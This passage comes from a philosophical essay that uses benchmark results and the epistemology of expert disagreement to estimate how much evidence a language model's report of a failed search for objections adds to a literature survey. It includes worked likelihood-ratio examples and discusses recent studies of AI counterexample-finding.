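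In the first of those trials, the average reviewer found only a quarter of the weaknesses, but 84% of reviewers found at least one, so only 16% could have given a null report. When a claim faces several serious objections, a search is therefore more likely to find at least one of them than to find any particular one. The difference is smaller than it would be if misses were independent, because they tend to occur together. Some reviewers were perhaps careless or lacked the right expertise. If every reviewer had an independent 25% chance of finding each weakness, only 10% would have found none.

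### A test that allows the answer "correct"

None of these benchmarks measured null reports directly, because the systems nearly always found something to criticize. On the 15 machine-learning papers without planted errors, GPT-5.5 raised 131 complaints after the short request, or almost nine per paper. Zubeldia and colleagues' panel of judges considered only 12 clearly false. Papers have faults, most of them minor, so a first-person null report usually means that the model found several faults and judged none of them serious.

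*MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) used a task with a clearer answer. Twelve models checked a colleague's medical physics calculations, such as the output of a radiotherapy beam. Half of the calculations were correct and half contained one planted error, and the models had to judge whether each one was correct. Five models caught at least 96.7% of the errors and raised false alarms on at most 4% of the correct calculations. A verdict of "correct" from any of these five would raise the probability that a calculation was correct from 50% to about 97%.

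Most of those errors were large, however, and a high average can hide a particular weakness. Nusrat also tested one specific mistake, leaving out a correction for how radiation weakens with distance. Three weaker models each accepted 16 to 18 of the 20 worksheets that contained it. One of them, GPT-6 Luna, had applied the correction in 17 of its own 20 calculations. Claude Opus 5.5 applied it in all 20 of its own, but accepted 6 of 20 wrong results from a colleague when it saw only the final results. So a model may use a consideration reliably in its own work and still fail to raise it against somebody else's. If an objection to Levy depended on such a consideration, the model's overall detection rate would greatly overstate the value of its null report.

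### Planted errors and real objections

Planted errors may be easier to find than real objections. Models wrote most of the planted errors, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that these may be skewed towards mistakes that models notice. A planted error also tends to clash with the rest of the paper, which was written to support the original text. But a philosophical argument can be consistent and still rest on a false premise.

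Human reviewers' comments also suggest that AI systems miss broad objections. In Nguyen and colleagues' comparison with published reviews, people wrote 39% of all comments but 80% of those about the paper as a whole, such as its novelty. They raised about nine concerns per paper that none of the AI systems raised, on matters such as scope and motivation. Serious objections to a philosophy paper are often this broad.

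Errors that people make by accident can also be very hard to find. In *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025), models had to find an input that would break a faulty computer program. The 324 programs were real entries in programming contests, and the median one had passed 17 tests before it failed. The best models succeeded less than 9% of the time, although they could have solved nearly half of the problems from scratch. The figure is weak evidence of current ability, because these models are now old and the researchers had removed programs that random inputs could break. But it is another case in which models were better at solving problems than at finding faults in other people's solutions.

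There are also reasons to think that planted errors are harder to find. A model gets credit only for the error that the researchers planted, whereas any serious objection to Levy would prevent a null report. Some planted errors are trivial, like a changed subscript, while a serious objection has to damage the main claim. The best system in Nguyen and colleagues' test found false claims far more often than altered formulas. When the researchers checked 40 of their planted errors by hand, they judged 33 valid, 2 not errors and 5 unclear, so a perfect reader would have scored below 100%.

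It is hard to say which effect is larger. A reasonable guess, though only a guess, is that a current model searching carefully for objections to a philosophical argument would find one 30% to 70% of the time when one exists. At those rates, a model's report that it searched and found no objection would move an undecided user to between 59% and 77%.

### The Counterexample Game

*The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026) comes much closer to philosophy. In it, language models attacked definitions, as philosophers have done since Plato. A philosopher wrote a simple definition for each of 20 concepts, such as friend, game, lying and forgiving. One copy of a model proposed a counterexample, a situation that the definition would classify wrongly. Another copy repaired the definition, and the process repeated. Claude Opus 4.5 played against itself for 1,200 rounds, in chains of ten.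 Three models from different companies, taking turns at random, played a further 6,000 rounds in chains of fifty.

Opus 4.5 also judged whether the counterexamples were valid. When it played against itself, it accepted 69% of the first counterexamples, 42% to 50% of those in the next two rounds, and 17% to 30% from the sixth round on. In the mixed chains, the share it accepted fell from 48% at the start to 9% at the end. The definitions in those chains grew from an average of 11 words to 95, but the model's own ratings of their accuracy stopped rising after the second round. Showing the models the earlier counterexamples and repairs made no real difference.

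The two researchers and three philosophy graduate students judged 60 of the counterexamples from the Opus chains. They accepted 32% on average, while Opus accepted 60% of the same set. Their individual judgments differed from Opus's in 108 cases, and in 96 of those the rater rejected a counterexample that Opus had accepted.

Everyone agreed on the best counterexamples. For instance, one definition called a game an activity done for fun, and the counterexample was a stressed professional poker player who isn't enjoying the game. Another counterexample described children playing make-believe without fixed rules. Opus accepted this as a game that the definition left out, appealing to psychologists and game theorists, but four of the five people said that make-believe without rules is not a game.

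The people also disagreed among themselves, with any two giving the same verdict on only 57% to 78% of the counterexamples, so their 32% is not an exact measure of the truth. A counterexample to a mathematical conjecture, like those that models proposed in the study of 200 conjectures, can usually be checked by calculation, but no calculation can settle whether make-believe is a game. Even so, the disagreement with Opus was so one-sided that Opus was almost certainly too generous, and Drucker and Mahowald treat its acceptance rates as upper limits.

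A model this generous towards objections will raise many false alarms. It would also give the first-person null report less often. That report need not be less informative, and could seem more impressive, because a model that readily accepts weak objections has found none it could accept. But this holds only if the model applies the same standard when it is free to stop searching, which the Counterexample Game could not test.

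The instructions always asked for a counterexample, and Drucker and Mahowald describe no option to answer "none". So the models never gave a null report, and the study provides no likelihood ratio for one. An invalid counterexample in the eighth round could mean that no valid counterexamples to the definition remained, or that some did and the model missed them. If the model could have answered "none", it might have done so exactly when its counterexamples were invalid, or it might have kept producing invalid ones.

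A forced task can still provide some evidence about null reports. The valid counterexamples show that the model can find some real faults in definitions when it has to answer, and how often it does so sets a rough upper limit on how often it would find them if it could give up. The invalid ones show that it will defend a poor objection when it has to produce one. To test null reports directly, researchers would have to let the model answer "none" and include definitions that have no counterexamples, just as half of Nusrat's calculations had no errors. Stipulated definitions would be a safe source, because a figure without three sides is not a triangle and so can't be a counterexample to the definition of one. For a contested concept like friendship, researchers would have only their own failed search as evidence that a definition has no counterexamples.

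## When a second report adds evidence to the first

If a model reports only a failed search for objections, its detection rate determines how strong that evidence is. But the user has usually just read that the literature contains no serious objection, so the failed search has to be judged by how much it adds to that report. Philosophers have long debated a similar question about human experts, namely how much evidence one adds by agreeing with another.

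### Followers of a guru

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a novice should choose between experts who disagree. Counting how many other experts support each side can mislead, because some of them may be like the followers of a guru, who believe whatever the guru believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, but a hundred of them add nothing to the guru's own word. Goldman concludes that if the novice knows that opinions are totally non-independent, only one of them should count.

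The likelihood ratio explains why. Suppose that two experts, X and Y, both believe a hypothesis H. Together, their beliefs have the ratio

[P(X believes H, if H is true) ÷ P(X believes H, if H is false)] × [P(Y agrees with X, if X believes H and H is true) ÷ P(Y agrees with X, if X believes H and H is false)]

If Y follows X blindly, both probabilities in the last bracket are 1, so the bracket is also 1. The novice should then be no more confident than after hearing X alone.

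The same thing happens if Y follows X only 80% of the time, whether X is right or wrong. The bracket is then 0.8 ÷ 0.8, which is still 1. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". For Y's agreement to add evidence, Y must be more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong. This can happen if Y reaches the belief without X, as a separate eyewitness would, or if Y listens to X's reasons, thinks of objections that X never considered, and finds that they fail. In the second case Y relies partly on X, but would have rejected some of X's mistakes.

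A model resembles this critical listener if it really searches for objections after its survey. If it instead writes "I tried to construct an objection and failed" after every survey that finds nothing, it is a non-discriminating reflector of its own survey.

### Followers who choose well

Coady (2006) replies in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that the formal argument for it makes an illegitimate assumption. In Alves and Posselt's account of the objection (*Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*), Goldman assumes that the probability of H stays the same when the novice learns that Y agrees with X. Coady thinks the probability can rise even if Y knows nothing about H, because Y may know a lot about X. For example, people who are bad at forecasting the weather may still be good judges of forecasters.

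Coady calls the ability to tell which colleagues to trust meta-expertise. In a review of Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, Alexandra (2014) finds the idea persuasive and applies it to climate change. Even if most climate scientists had simply accepted a few colleagues' conclusions, their acceptance would be strong evidence, because they know which colleagues to trust.

In an invented example, 100 of 200 rain forecasts come from good forecasters, who are right 90% of the time, and the other 100 come from people who guess and are right half the time. Overall, 140 of the 200 forecasts (70%) are right. Someone who knows about forecasters but not about weather endorses 80 of the good forecasters' predictions and 20 of the guessers'. Of these 100 endorsed forecasts, 82 are right.

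So Coady is correct that the endorsement is evidence. But it also passes Goldman's test, because the follower endorsed 59% of the right forecasts and only 30% of the wrong ones. The example is therefore consistent with Goldman's equation, and it shows that a person can discriminate between true and false claims without examining them. A first-person null report could in principle work the same way. If a model added it only when its survey had been thorough, the report would be some evidence even if the model had never searched for new objections.

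Jennifer Lackey goes further in a 2013 paper, arguing that even a completely dependent belief can add evidence. Alves and Posselt adapt one of her examples. Two food analysts, Catarina and Daniel, test a pizza after a customer with coeliac disease falls ill. Catarina says it contained gluten and Daniel says it didn't. A third analyst, Abigail, missed the test but listens to both and sides with Catarina. Abigail relies on Catarina's word, but she has checked it against what she knows about food analysis and about Catarina, and would have rejected it if something had seemed wrong. Lackey calls this dependence autonomous and holds that Catarina and Abigail together provide more support than Catarina alone.

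Lackey agrees that Abigail would add no evidence if she merely parroted Catarina. But Lackey doesn't think we need a principle about dependence to explain this, because someone who would repeat anything is irrational and so isn't the other analysts' equal.

In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett makes two replies. First, someone who blindly copies another person is exactly as accurate as that person. If being equally likely to be right makes two experts equals, the copier is an equal whose opinion adds nothing, so a principle about dependence is still needed. Second, extra opinions sometimes add nothing even when everyone is rational. Suppose there are two methods of telling a chicken's sex, one based on head movements and the other on strut. Each is right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies either. Dawn watches a chicken's head and says it is female, while millions of people watch its strut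 and say it is male. An onlooker should still think the two answers equally likely. If Dawn had said nothing, the onlooker should be 90% confident that the chicken is male, whether one person or millions had watched its strut.

### Could the answer have been predicted?

Barnett proposes that a second person's belief is completely dependent on a first person's if someone who knew the first belief could have been certain of the second in advance. The strut-watchers' beliefs are dependent in this way, because anyone who has heard one of them can predict the rest.

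Most of Barnett's cases involve students taking a logic exam. Suppose Beth answers five out of six questions correctly, and Chad, who sits nearby, copies all her answers without thinking. An onlooker who has seen Beth's answer to a question should be 83% confident in it, and should stay at 83% after seeing Chad's, because Chad's answer is entirely predictable from Beth's.

Now suppose that Chad checks each of Beth's answers and has a 50% chance of noticing and correcting each mistake. Out of 600 answers, Beth gets 500 right and 100 wrong. If Chad never changes a right answer, he agrees with all 500 right answers and 50 of the wrong ones. When they agree, they are right 500 times in 550, so the onlooker's confidence should rise to 91%. But if Chad never changes any of Beth's answers, his agreement is again predictable and adds no evidence, however long he spends checking.

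The test also explains Lackey's example. If an onlooker doesn't know whether Chad considers Beth reliable, seeing him copy her answer shows that he does, which is evidence that the answer is correct. An onlooker who already knows that Chad trusts Beth learns nothing more from the copying, and would have just as much reason to believe her if Chad had missed the exam.

A case Barnett calls noisy copying is harder for the test. Chad rolls a die before each question, then gives the opposite of Beth's answer if he rolls a six and copies her otherwise. Nobody can predict his answer with certainty, and he is right 72% of the time. Yet his answer adds no evidence for someone who has seen Beth's, because it shows only whether he rolled a six.

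An unpredictable answer is therefore informative only if the unpredictable part is related to the truth. Goldman's test handles this case more directly, since Chad agrees with Beth five times in six whether she is right or wrong. This matters for language models because they usually choose their words partly at random. If a model reports an objection to a paper on one attempt and none on the next, the user can't assume that either report is evidence about the paper.

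Barnett adds that we should judge particular opinions, and not just the people who hold them. Suppose Beth writes her confidence next to each answer. Chad copies her when she is 90% confident, her maximum, and otherwise works out the problem himself. His agreement then adds evidence only for her less confident answers. Similarly, a model might look for new objections only when its survey had left room for doubt. Its first-person null report would then add evidence for only some papers, even if it used the same words each time.

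### Why a common cause does not settle the matter

The argument that the first-person report is redundant relies on both reports coming from the corpus, but a shared origin doesn't by itself make a report redundant. An opinion taken from someone else can still add evidence, as Chad's double-checked answers do. Opinions can also be completely dependent even when the people who hold them are unconnected, as with strut-watchers who each discovered the method alone.

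In another of Barnett's cases, Beth and Chad never copy each other but have the same teacher, who explains some topics well and others badly. They tend to get the same questions wrong, so their agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right than if their mistakes were unrelated. It is still some evidence as long as they sometimes make different mistakes.

If Beth and Chad are each right five times in six (83%), and their answers are conditionally independent, both are right with probability 25/36 and both are wrong with probability 1/36. When they agree on a yes-or-no question, the chance that they are right is therefore 25/26, or 96%. Because they had the same teacher, their answers are not fully independent, so the chance would be somewhere between 83% and 96%.

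The chance that two students are right when they agree can even exceed 96% if they have complementary strengths. Suppose both are right on two thirds of the questions, and exactly one is right on each of the others. Each could still be right five times in six, but they would never agree on a wrong answer, so they would be right whenever they agreed. Knowing that two students had the same teacher, or that two reports draw on the same corpus, doesn't tell us where in this range they fall. That depends on how often they make the same mistakes, which researchers have to measure.

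Stegenga and Menon argue in *Robustness and Independent Evidence* that lines of evidence can rely on different materials, assumptions or theories and still lack the probabilistic independence that would make their agreement very persuasive. A user who gives the search to another company's model therefore can't assume that model's failures are independent of the survey's.

Reducing the dependence should still help. In *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, Dellsén describes a doctor who sets aside a colleague's diagnosis when giving a second opinion and reports only what the symptoms and test results suggest. He measures dependence by dividing the probability that all the experts accept a claim by the product of their individual probabilities of accepting it. He proves that if two groups have members who are individually just as likely to accept the claim, and the groups are just as likely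 to agree on it if it is true, then agreement in the less dependent group is stronger evidence. That group is less likely to agree on the claim overall, so it must be less likely to agree on it if it is false.

A user can ask for objections in a new conversation that doesn't contain the survey. The model then can't just repeat a verdict it has already written, but it still has the same weights and may miss the same objections.

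### The added likelihood ratio

Goldman's last bracket becomes the added likelihood ratio when the two opinions are null reports:

added likelihood ratio = P(search fails | survey found nothing, no objection exists) ÷ P(search fails | survey found nothing, an objection exists)

The vertical line means "given that", and "search fails" is short for the model's report that its search failed.

If the first-person report merely echoes the survey, the model gives it whenever the survey finds nothing, so both probabilities and their ratio are 1. If the model does search and never raises false alarms, the top probability is still 1 but the bottom one is lower. The ratio is then 1 ÷ (1 − d), as it was for a single report, except that d is now the detection rate for objections that the survey missed. Objections that the survey would have found don't count toward d, because the user would then never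 have received the attributed null report.

In *The Epistemology of Disagreement*, Mulligan gives the general rule for any number of opinions, which is that each one contributes a factor calculated on the assumption that the earlier opinions are already known. Mulligan imagines three professional gamblers who are equally good at picking winning horses. Two judge by how the horses look on the morning of the race, and tend to win and lose together. The third uses a mathematical system. Someone who has heard from one of the first two will usually learn more from the third than from the other one who judges by looks.

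The same rule applies if a user asks a model to search repeatedly. Each new failure adds evidence only in proportion to the model's chance of finding an objection that all the earlier attempts missed. If the first few attempts would have caught most of the objections the model can construct, the tenth failure will add very little.

A user who averaged the two reports would also go wrong. Mulligan points out that if people share the same confidence, an average can never exceed it. If Beth and Chad work independently and each answer warrants 83% confidence, the average is 83%, but their agreement warrants 96%. The average would also be 83% if Chad had copied Beth, so it doesn't show whether the second opinion is useful or just a copy.

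### A worked example

Dependence between sources can matter a great deal or hardly at all, and philosophers have often argued about it without numbers. In a related debate over whether a majority of philosophers is more likely to be right, *Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement* notes that neither side had estimated how much harm dependence does. An invented example shows how dependence affects null reports.

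In a hypothetical set of 1,000 philosophy papers, 500 face no serious objection and 250 face a published one. Another 150 face an unpublished objection that the model has some chance of constructing, and the last 100 face an unpublished objection that it cannot construct. For simplicity, no paper faces more than one serious objection, and the model never raises a false alarm.

The survey misses 20% of the published objections and all of the unpublished ones. The search misses 90% of the published objections that the survey missed, 50% of the unpublished objections that the model is capable of finding, and all of the unpublished objections that it can't find.

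| Kind of paper | All papers | Survey finds nothing | Search also fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| No serious objection | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Published objection | 250 | 50 | 45 |
| Unpublished, within reach | 150 | 150 | 75 |
| Unpublished, out of reach | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 800 | 720 |
| Share with no serious objection | 50% | 62.5% | 69.4% |

The attributed report raises the chance that a paper faces no serious objection from 50% to 62.5%, and the first-person report raises it further to 69.4%. Of the 300 papers whose objections the survey missed, 220 (73.3%) also receive the first-person report, so the added likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.733, or 1.36. If the first-person report merely repeated the attributed report, all 800 papers would receive it and the chance would stay at 62.5%.

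Suppose that researchers had tested the search by itself. It would have done much better, because it finds most of the published objections that the survey also finds. It misses the published objection in 70 of the 250 papers that have one, or 28%. Adding the 75 and 100 unpublished objections that it misses gives 245 misses out of 500, or 49%. A user who treated the reports as conditionally independent would calculate the search's likelihood ratio as 1 ÷ 0.49, or 2.04, and would end up 77.3% confident. The search would appear to add about 15 percentage points, but it adds about 7.

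Some of this error arises because the search and the survey tend to miss the same objections. The search misses 90% of the published objections that the survey missed, but only 28% of published objections overall. If the search missed 28% of published objections whether or not the survey had found them, the correct figure would be 72.6%.

That figure is still well below 77.3%. The rest of the error arises because the survey has already removed most papers with published objections, which are the objections the search is best at finding. Most objections to the remaining papers are unpublished and harder to construct. So a user who multiplies the separate ratios could still be wrong, even if the survey and the search shared no blind spots.

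### Three quantities that decide the matter

How much the failed search adds depends on three quantities:

- c, the chance that the search constructs an unpublished objection, if there is one
- r, the chance that the search catches a published objection that the survey missed
- s, the chance that a search took place at all

If w is the share of the missed objections that are published, and the model reports a failure whenever it doesn't search, then

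added likelihood ratio = 1 ÷ (1 − s × (w × r + (1 − w) × c))

In the example, 50 of the 300 missed objections are published, so w is one sixth. The search finds 5 of those 50, so r is 10%. It constructs 75 of the 250 unpublished objections, so c is 30%. A search always takes place, so s is 100%. The formula again gives 1.36. The next table changes one quantity at a time.

| Change to the example | Chance of no serious objection after both reports |
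|---|---|
| No change | 69.4% |
| The search constructs no unpublished objections | 62.9% |
| The search constructs all 150 within the model's reach | 77.5% |
| The search catches no published objections that the survey missed | 69.0% |
| The search catches all of them | 74.1% |
| The search takes place half the time | 65.8% |
| The search never takes place | 62.5% |

Here the model's ability to construct unpublished objections matters most, because five sixths of the objections the survey missed are unpublished. This is probably typical of recent papers such as Levy's.

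When an argument is well known and the survey is mediocre, the search's ability to catch published objections that the survey missed could matter more than its ability to find new ones. Suppose that, out of 1,000 famous arguments, 500 face no serious objection, 400 face a published one, 60 face an unpublished one within the model's reach, and 40 face one beyond it. If the survey misses half of the published objections and reports none for a given argument, the user can again be 62.5% confident that the argument faces no serious objection. If the search catches 10% of the published objections that the survey missed, and half of the unpublished ones within reach, its failure raises this confidence to 66.7%. If it catches 60% of the missed published ones instead, its failure raises the confidence to 76.9%. So two users with the same confidence after the survey may need to know different things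 about the model.

The chance that a search took place matters in both cases because it multiplies every other factor. In the first example, a user who thinks there is a 50% chance that the model searched should move from 62.5% to 65.8% instead of 69.4%, which is a bit less than half of the full increase.

### Material the user has already counted

According to premise 3 of the argument for redundancy, a report adds no evidence if it draws only on material the user has already counted. In the worked example, the failed search raises the user's confidence even if it uses the same corpus as the survey. The user has counted what the survey found in the corpus, but nobody has yet worked out everything that follows from it.

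For a simpler case, suppose someone tests whether 8,051 is prime by dividing it by every prime below 50, and none divides it evenly. This person had the number and the rules of division from the start, and has learned nothing new about the outside world. But most non-prime numbers of about this size have a factor below 50, so the failure to find one is good evidence that 8,051 is prime. The evidence is misleading here, because 8,051 is 83 × 97, and a null report can mislead in the same way.

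Premise 3 would be true for a perfect reasoner, who would immediately see everything that follows from the available material without having to search. Users, language models and Goldman's critical listener are not perfect reasoners. The listener can give the novice new evidence without making any new observations, just by thinking through objections that the first expert overlooked.

The defence of the premise is that a failed search only goes over the same material again, and this is true of some searches. Someone who has divided 8,051 by 2, 3 and 5 learns almost nothing by repeating those divisions. But dividing it by 7, 11 and 13 is a new test, even though it uses the same number and the same rules. Similarly, a model that only reconsiders the published objections to a paper is repeating its survey, but it runs a new test if it checks the paper's premises against cases nobody has applied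 to them.

The argument for redundancy therefore depends much more on the strong form of premise 2 than on premise 3. If models could produce only objections already in their corpus, c would be zero, and the failed search in the first example would raise the user's probability from 62.5% to only 62.9%.

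## Whether a model can construct objections its corpus does not contain

Whether a model can produce only objections already in its corpus depends partly on what "in the corpus" means, because a model can draw on a body of text in several ways.

### Repeating, applying and inventing

Suppose a user asks for objections to the claim that knowledge is justified true belief, and the model describes the counterexamples Edmund Gettier published in 1963. In each, someone has good reasons for a belief that is true only by luck. Philosophers have discussed these cases for decades, so the model is repeating an objection from its corpus.

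The user then supplies a new paper that defines successful trust as well-founded reliance on someone who turns out to tell the truth. The model objects that the trusted person might have meant to lie and told the truth by mistake. Nobody has made this objection to the paper, but it is Gettier's type of objection applied to a new target. To do what Gettier did, the model would have to invent an objection that needs a new idea.

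A model that could only repeat published objections would never construct an unpublished one. Then c, the chance that the search constructs an unpublished objection if there is one, would be zero, and the search would add nothing to the survey. A model that can apply known types of objection has a c above zero, even if it never produces a new idea. Philosophers publish many objections of this kind. Levy's reply, for example, uses Joshi's own premise against Joshi's conclusion, a type of objection that critics have used since antiquity.

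A defender of premise 2 therefore has to show that models cannot even apply what they have learned to new targets, so a critic can challenge the premise without showing that models can invent anything.

### Tracing answers to training documents

By 2024, researchers could trace some of a model's answers to the training documents behind them. The direct way to find out whether a document mattered is to retrain the model without it and compare the two models, but doing this for millions of documents would take far too much compute. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes et al., 2024) instead used influence functions, which estimate how removing a document from the training data would have changed the model's weights, and how much that change would have raised or lowered the probability of a given answer.

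They applied this to two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, and to a sample of 5 million training documents. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 reasoning questions, such as the value of (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line. The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's. For the reasoning questions it almost never appeared there, even when it was somewhere in the sample.

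The documents that influenced the reasoning answers mostly showed how to solve that kind of problem, often in formulas or computer code. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question tended to influence the answers to others, whereas the answer to each factual question depended on a largely separate set of documents. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models had learned procedures rather than retrieving answers.

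This is evidence of application, but only for school arithmetic and algebra, and the researchers chose types of problem that the models already solved at least 80% of the time. Finding the flaw in an argument is much harder than putting new numbers into a familiar formula. Since then, open models such as Olmo 3 have made it easier to trace answers to training data, but the developers of the strongest models keep their data private. Stronger evidence now comes from problems whose answers nobody had written down.

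### Derivative testimony

Someone could accept all of this and still say that a model's output is a kind of derivative testimony, which only passes on what people have already found out. On this view, a failed search reflects the limits of other people's thinking. Reynolds (2026) develops a careful version of this view in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*. Reynolds argues that a text-trained model inherits the effects of past correction, because people checked and revised many of the claims it learned from. But once training ends, a new fact can change the model's output only if a live source, such as a search tool, a sensor or a program it can run, supplies that fact.

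Reynolds gives the example of the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead." A laboratory instrument that produces this reading would give a different one if the amount of lead were different. A model without tools might write the same sentence because such numbers are common in laboratory reports, and it would do so whatever the sample contained.

This account suggests that c depends on the kind of objection, not that it is zero. A model needs only the paper and some skill in reasoning to notice that two of Levy's premises conflict, but it would need access to the new results to notice that a survey Levy relied on had since failed to replicate. Reynolds predicts a similar pattern for interventions, with consistency checks helping most where coherence is lacking and retrieval helping most where records are lacking. These are predictions for researchers to test, but they give a user good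 reason to discount a closed-book search when a claim depends on recent facts.

### Two hundred conjectures

*Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* comes closest to measuring c, though only in mathematics. The researchers collected conjectures from papers posted since February 2026, removed those a model judged settled, and drew 200 papers at random, with one conjecture from each. A valid counterexample is the strongest possible objection to a conjecture, and the literature would rarely contain one for conjectures this recent.

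In the first pass, GPT-5.6 Sol received the full paper and could search the web. It had to return a proof, a counterexample or "unresolved", and it was instructed that a flawed solution was far worse than an honest "unresolved". Two stronger models then tried whatever remained, with access to the earlier attempts.

| Pass | Model | Conjectures tried | Counterexamples | Proofs | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
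| 1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 49 | 33 | 118 |
| 2 | GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 118 | 15 | 11 | 92 |
| 3 | GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92 | 6 | 11 | 75 |

The three passes proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. The first pass left 118 conjectures unresolved. Later passes proposed counterexamples to 21 of these (18%) and proofs of another 22, leaving 75 unresolved.

An "unresolved" verdict resembles a first-person null report, except that the model has also failed to find a proof, which is evidence against the conjecture. Of the 125 conjectures that at least one pass resolved, 55 (44%) are true, assuming every resolution is correct. The first pass found counterexamples to 49 of the 70 false ones, a detection rate of 70%. It found no counterexample to the other 21 false conjectures or to the 55 true ones, so a conjecture in this group has a 72% chance of being true. If the first pass found no proof either, the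 chance falls to 51%, because only 22 true conjectures remain alongside the 21 false ones. The failure to find a proof therefore cancels most of the increase from 44% to 72%.

Philosophers can rarely prove a position, so a failed search for objections to Levy's paper resembles the case where the user knows only that the model found no counterexample. But 70% is probably an overestimate even for mathematics, because some of the 75 unresolved conjectures may also be false. If 20 of them were, the first pass would have found counterexamples to 49 of 90 false conjectures, or 54%.

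The 18% shows that when one model fails, others can still find a lot that it missed, at little expense. The median cost per conjecture was $0.97 for the first pass, $0.41 for the second and $1.71 for the third. The later passes used stronger models and gave them notes from the earlier attempts, so the 18% doesn't show what a user would gain by asking the same model again.

A reader also could not easily have told which failures later passes would overturn. The unresolved answers often looked impressive, with a median of five to eight proved statements depending on the pass, but neither an answer's length nor its number of proved statements predicted whether the next pass would succeed.

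### Why the researchers took web search away

After the first pass, the researchers removed web search because some answers seemed to focus on reviewing the literature instead of working on the problem. They suspect that their own request for precise citations made this worse. The median number of search queries per conjecture was 40. For the later passes, they told the models to work closed-book, not to discuss the state of the literature, and not to infer that a conjecture was unsolvable because the paper called it open.

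The researchers also changed the models and the prompts when they removed web search, so the study can't show that removing it helped. The later passes also had indirect access to the literature, through notes from a first pass that had searched it. But the problem the researchers noticed matters for null reports. If a user asks a model to survey the literature and construct objections in a single request, the model may spend most of its effort on the survey, and its failed search for objections would then be little more than a second survey.

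*AgentIdeaBench* (Mo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) asked models for new hypotheses in 40 narrow fields of computer science, physics, biology, chemistry and medicine. In one condition the models received a fixed list of papers, and in the other they searched for their own. AI critics scored each hypothesis, checking its originality against earlier papers. Searching made the hypotheses clearer, more specific and more feasible, but measured originality stayed about the same. This suggests that letting a model explore the literature won't by itself give it more original ideas. The models had papers to read in both conditions, so the study didn't test closed-book work.

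### How new the counterexamples were

To assess novelty, the researchers asked a fresh copy of the model behind each counterexample to put it in one of four categories:

- off-the-shelf, meaning that a specialist would have it on a standard list of things to try
- a standard construction, which a specialist could get from such examples by routine changes
- a nontrivial modification, built from known ingredients but requiring a choice that isn't obvious
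- genuinely novel, meaning that it can't be reduced to known ingredients

They did this only for counterexamples that had passed a correctness check. In the first two passes, about 60% were off-the-shelf and the rest were standard constructions. In the third pass, five of the six were nontrivial modifications.

So the models were mostly applying known ideas, but that is enough to make c greater than zero. One of the counterexamples was a ring of five points, each joined to its two neighbours. Any graph theorist knows this graph, but perhaps none had noticed that it contradicted a conjecture from 2026. Many of the counterexamples were easy, which also shows that a lack of published objections can be very weak evidence for a recent claim. Some authors had apparently published conjectures without trying the examples a specialist would try first.

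No experts checked these solutions. A new copy of the same model reviewed each one and approved 84%, but it could easily share the mistakes of the copy that wrote them. The researchers also warn against reading their figures as a rate of newly solved problems.

Some counterexamples also relied on careless wording. One was the trivial group, which has a single element, and another was a graph with a single point, which the model labelled a "literal counterexample". The people who posed those conjectures probably meant to exclude such cases and forgot to say so. Answering "people trust experts" by naming one person who doesn't is the same kind of objection. It is literally correct, but it shouldn't lower anyone's confidence in the intended claim. If errors and loopholes accounted for a third of the 21 later counterexamples, the share of first failures overturned would fall from 18% to 12%.

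### Refutations that the literature lacked

Models also settled several famous conjectures in 2026. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs for some constant C, and this exponent slowly approaches 1 as n grows. Erdős conjectured that the exponent must approach 1 in every arrangement. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had refuted this by constructing arrangements in which the exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that this amount can be 0.014.

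A model that surveyed the literature a month before the unit distance conjecture was disproved would have found no refutation. It would have found evidence for the conjecture, including proofs that in some sense it holds for most other ways of measuring distance. The problem was also widely studied. In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), Noga Alon says it would be fair to assume that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about it. A report that the literature contained no refutation would have been accurate and well supported, but it would have misled readers about whether the conjecture was true.

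Most of the ideas in the refutation were already in the literature. Erdős's grid corresponds to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are whole numbers. The model replaced them with larger number systems that algebraic number theorists had studied for decades. Alon and colleagues trace important steps to earlier papers on other subjects. They say the new step was to use an infinite sequence of these systems, of ever higher degree, whereas earlier work on similar counting problems had used only one. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told Scientific American (*OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*) that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming."

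Thomas Bloom lists four things a mathematician would have needed to find the disproof: a lot of time for the problem, a serious wish to disprove what Erdős believed, confidence that the original grid could be generalized, and enough knowledge of a difficult branch of number theory. Only the last is knowledge. The other three concern where people chose to spend their effort, and most people had tried to prove the conjecture.

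Timothy Gowers makes a similar point by imagining the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct the argument. The first might be "Look for a counterexample", which contains only one bit of information but would have been very valuable, because most experts thought the conjecture was true. Gowers had thought about the problem a little and never considered trying to disprove it. A later hint, which Sawin suggested, is to try number systems of increasing degree. Gowers suspects the whole series would be fairly short.

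Asking a model to construct a serious objection already gives it the first of these hints. The literature on a widely accepted claim may contain few attempts to refute it because few people thought it was worth trying. A model that really tries to refute the claim is doing something most authors in its corpus did not do, even if it knows nothing they didn't.

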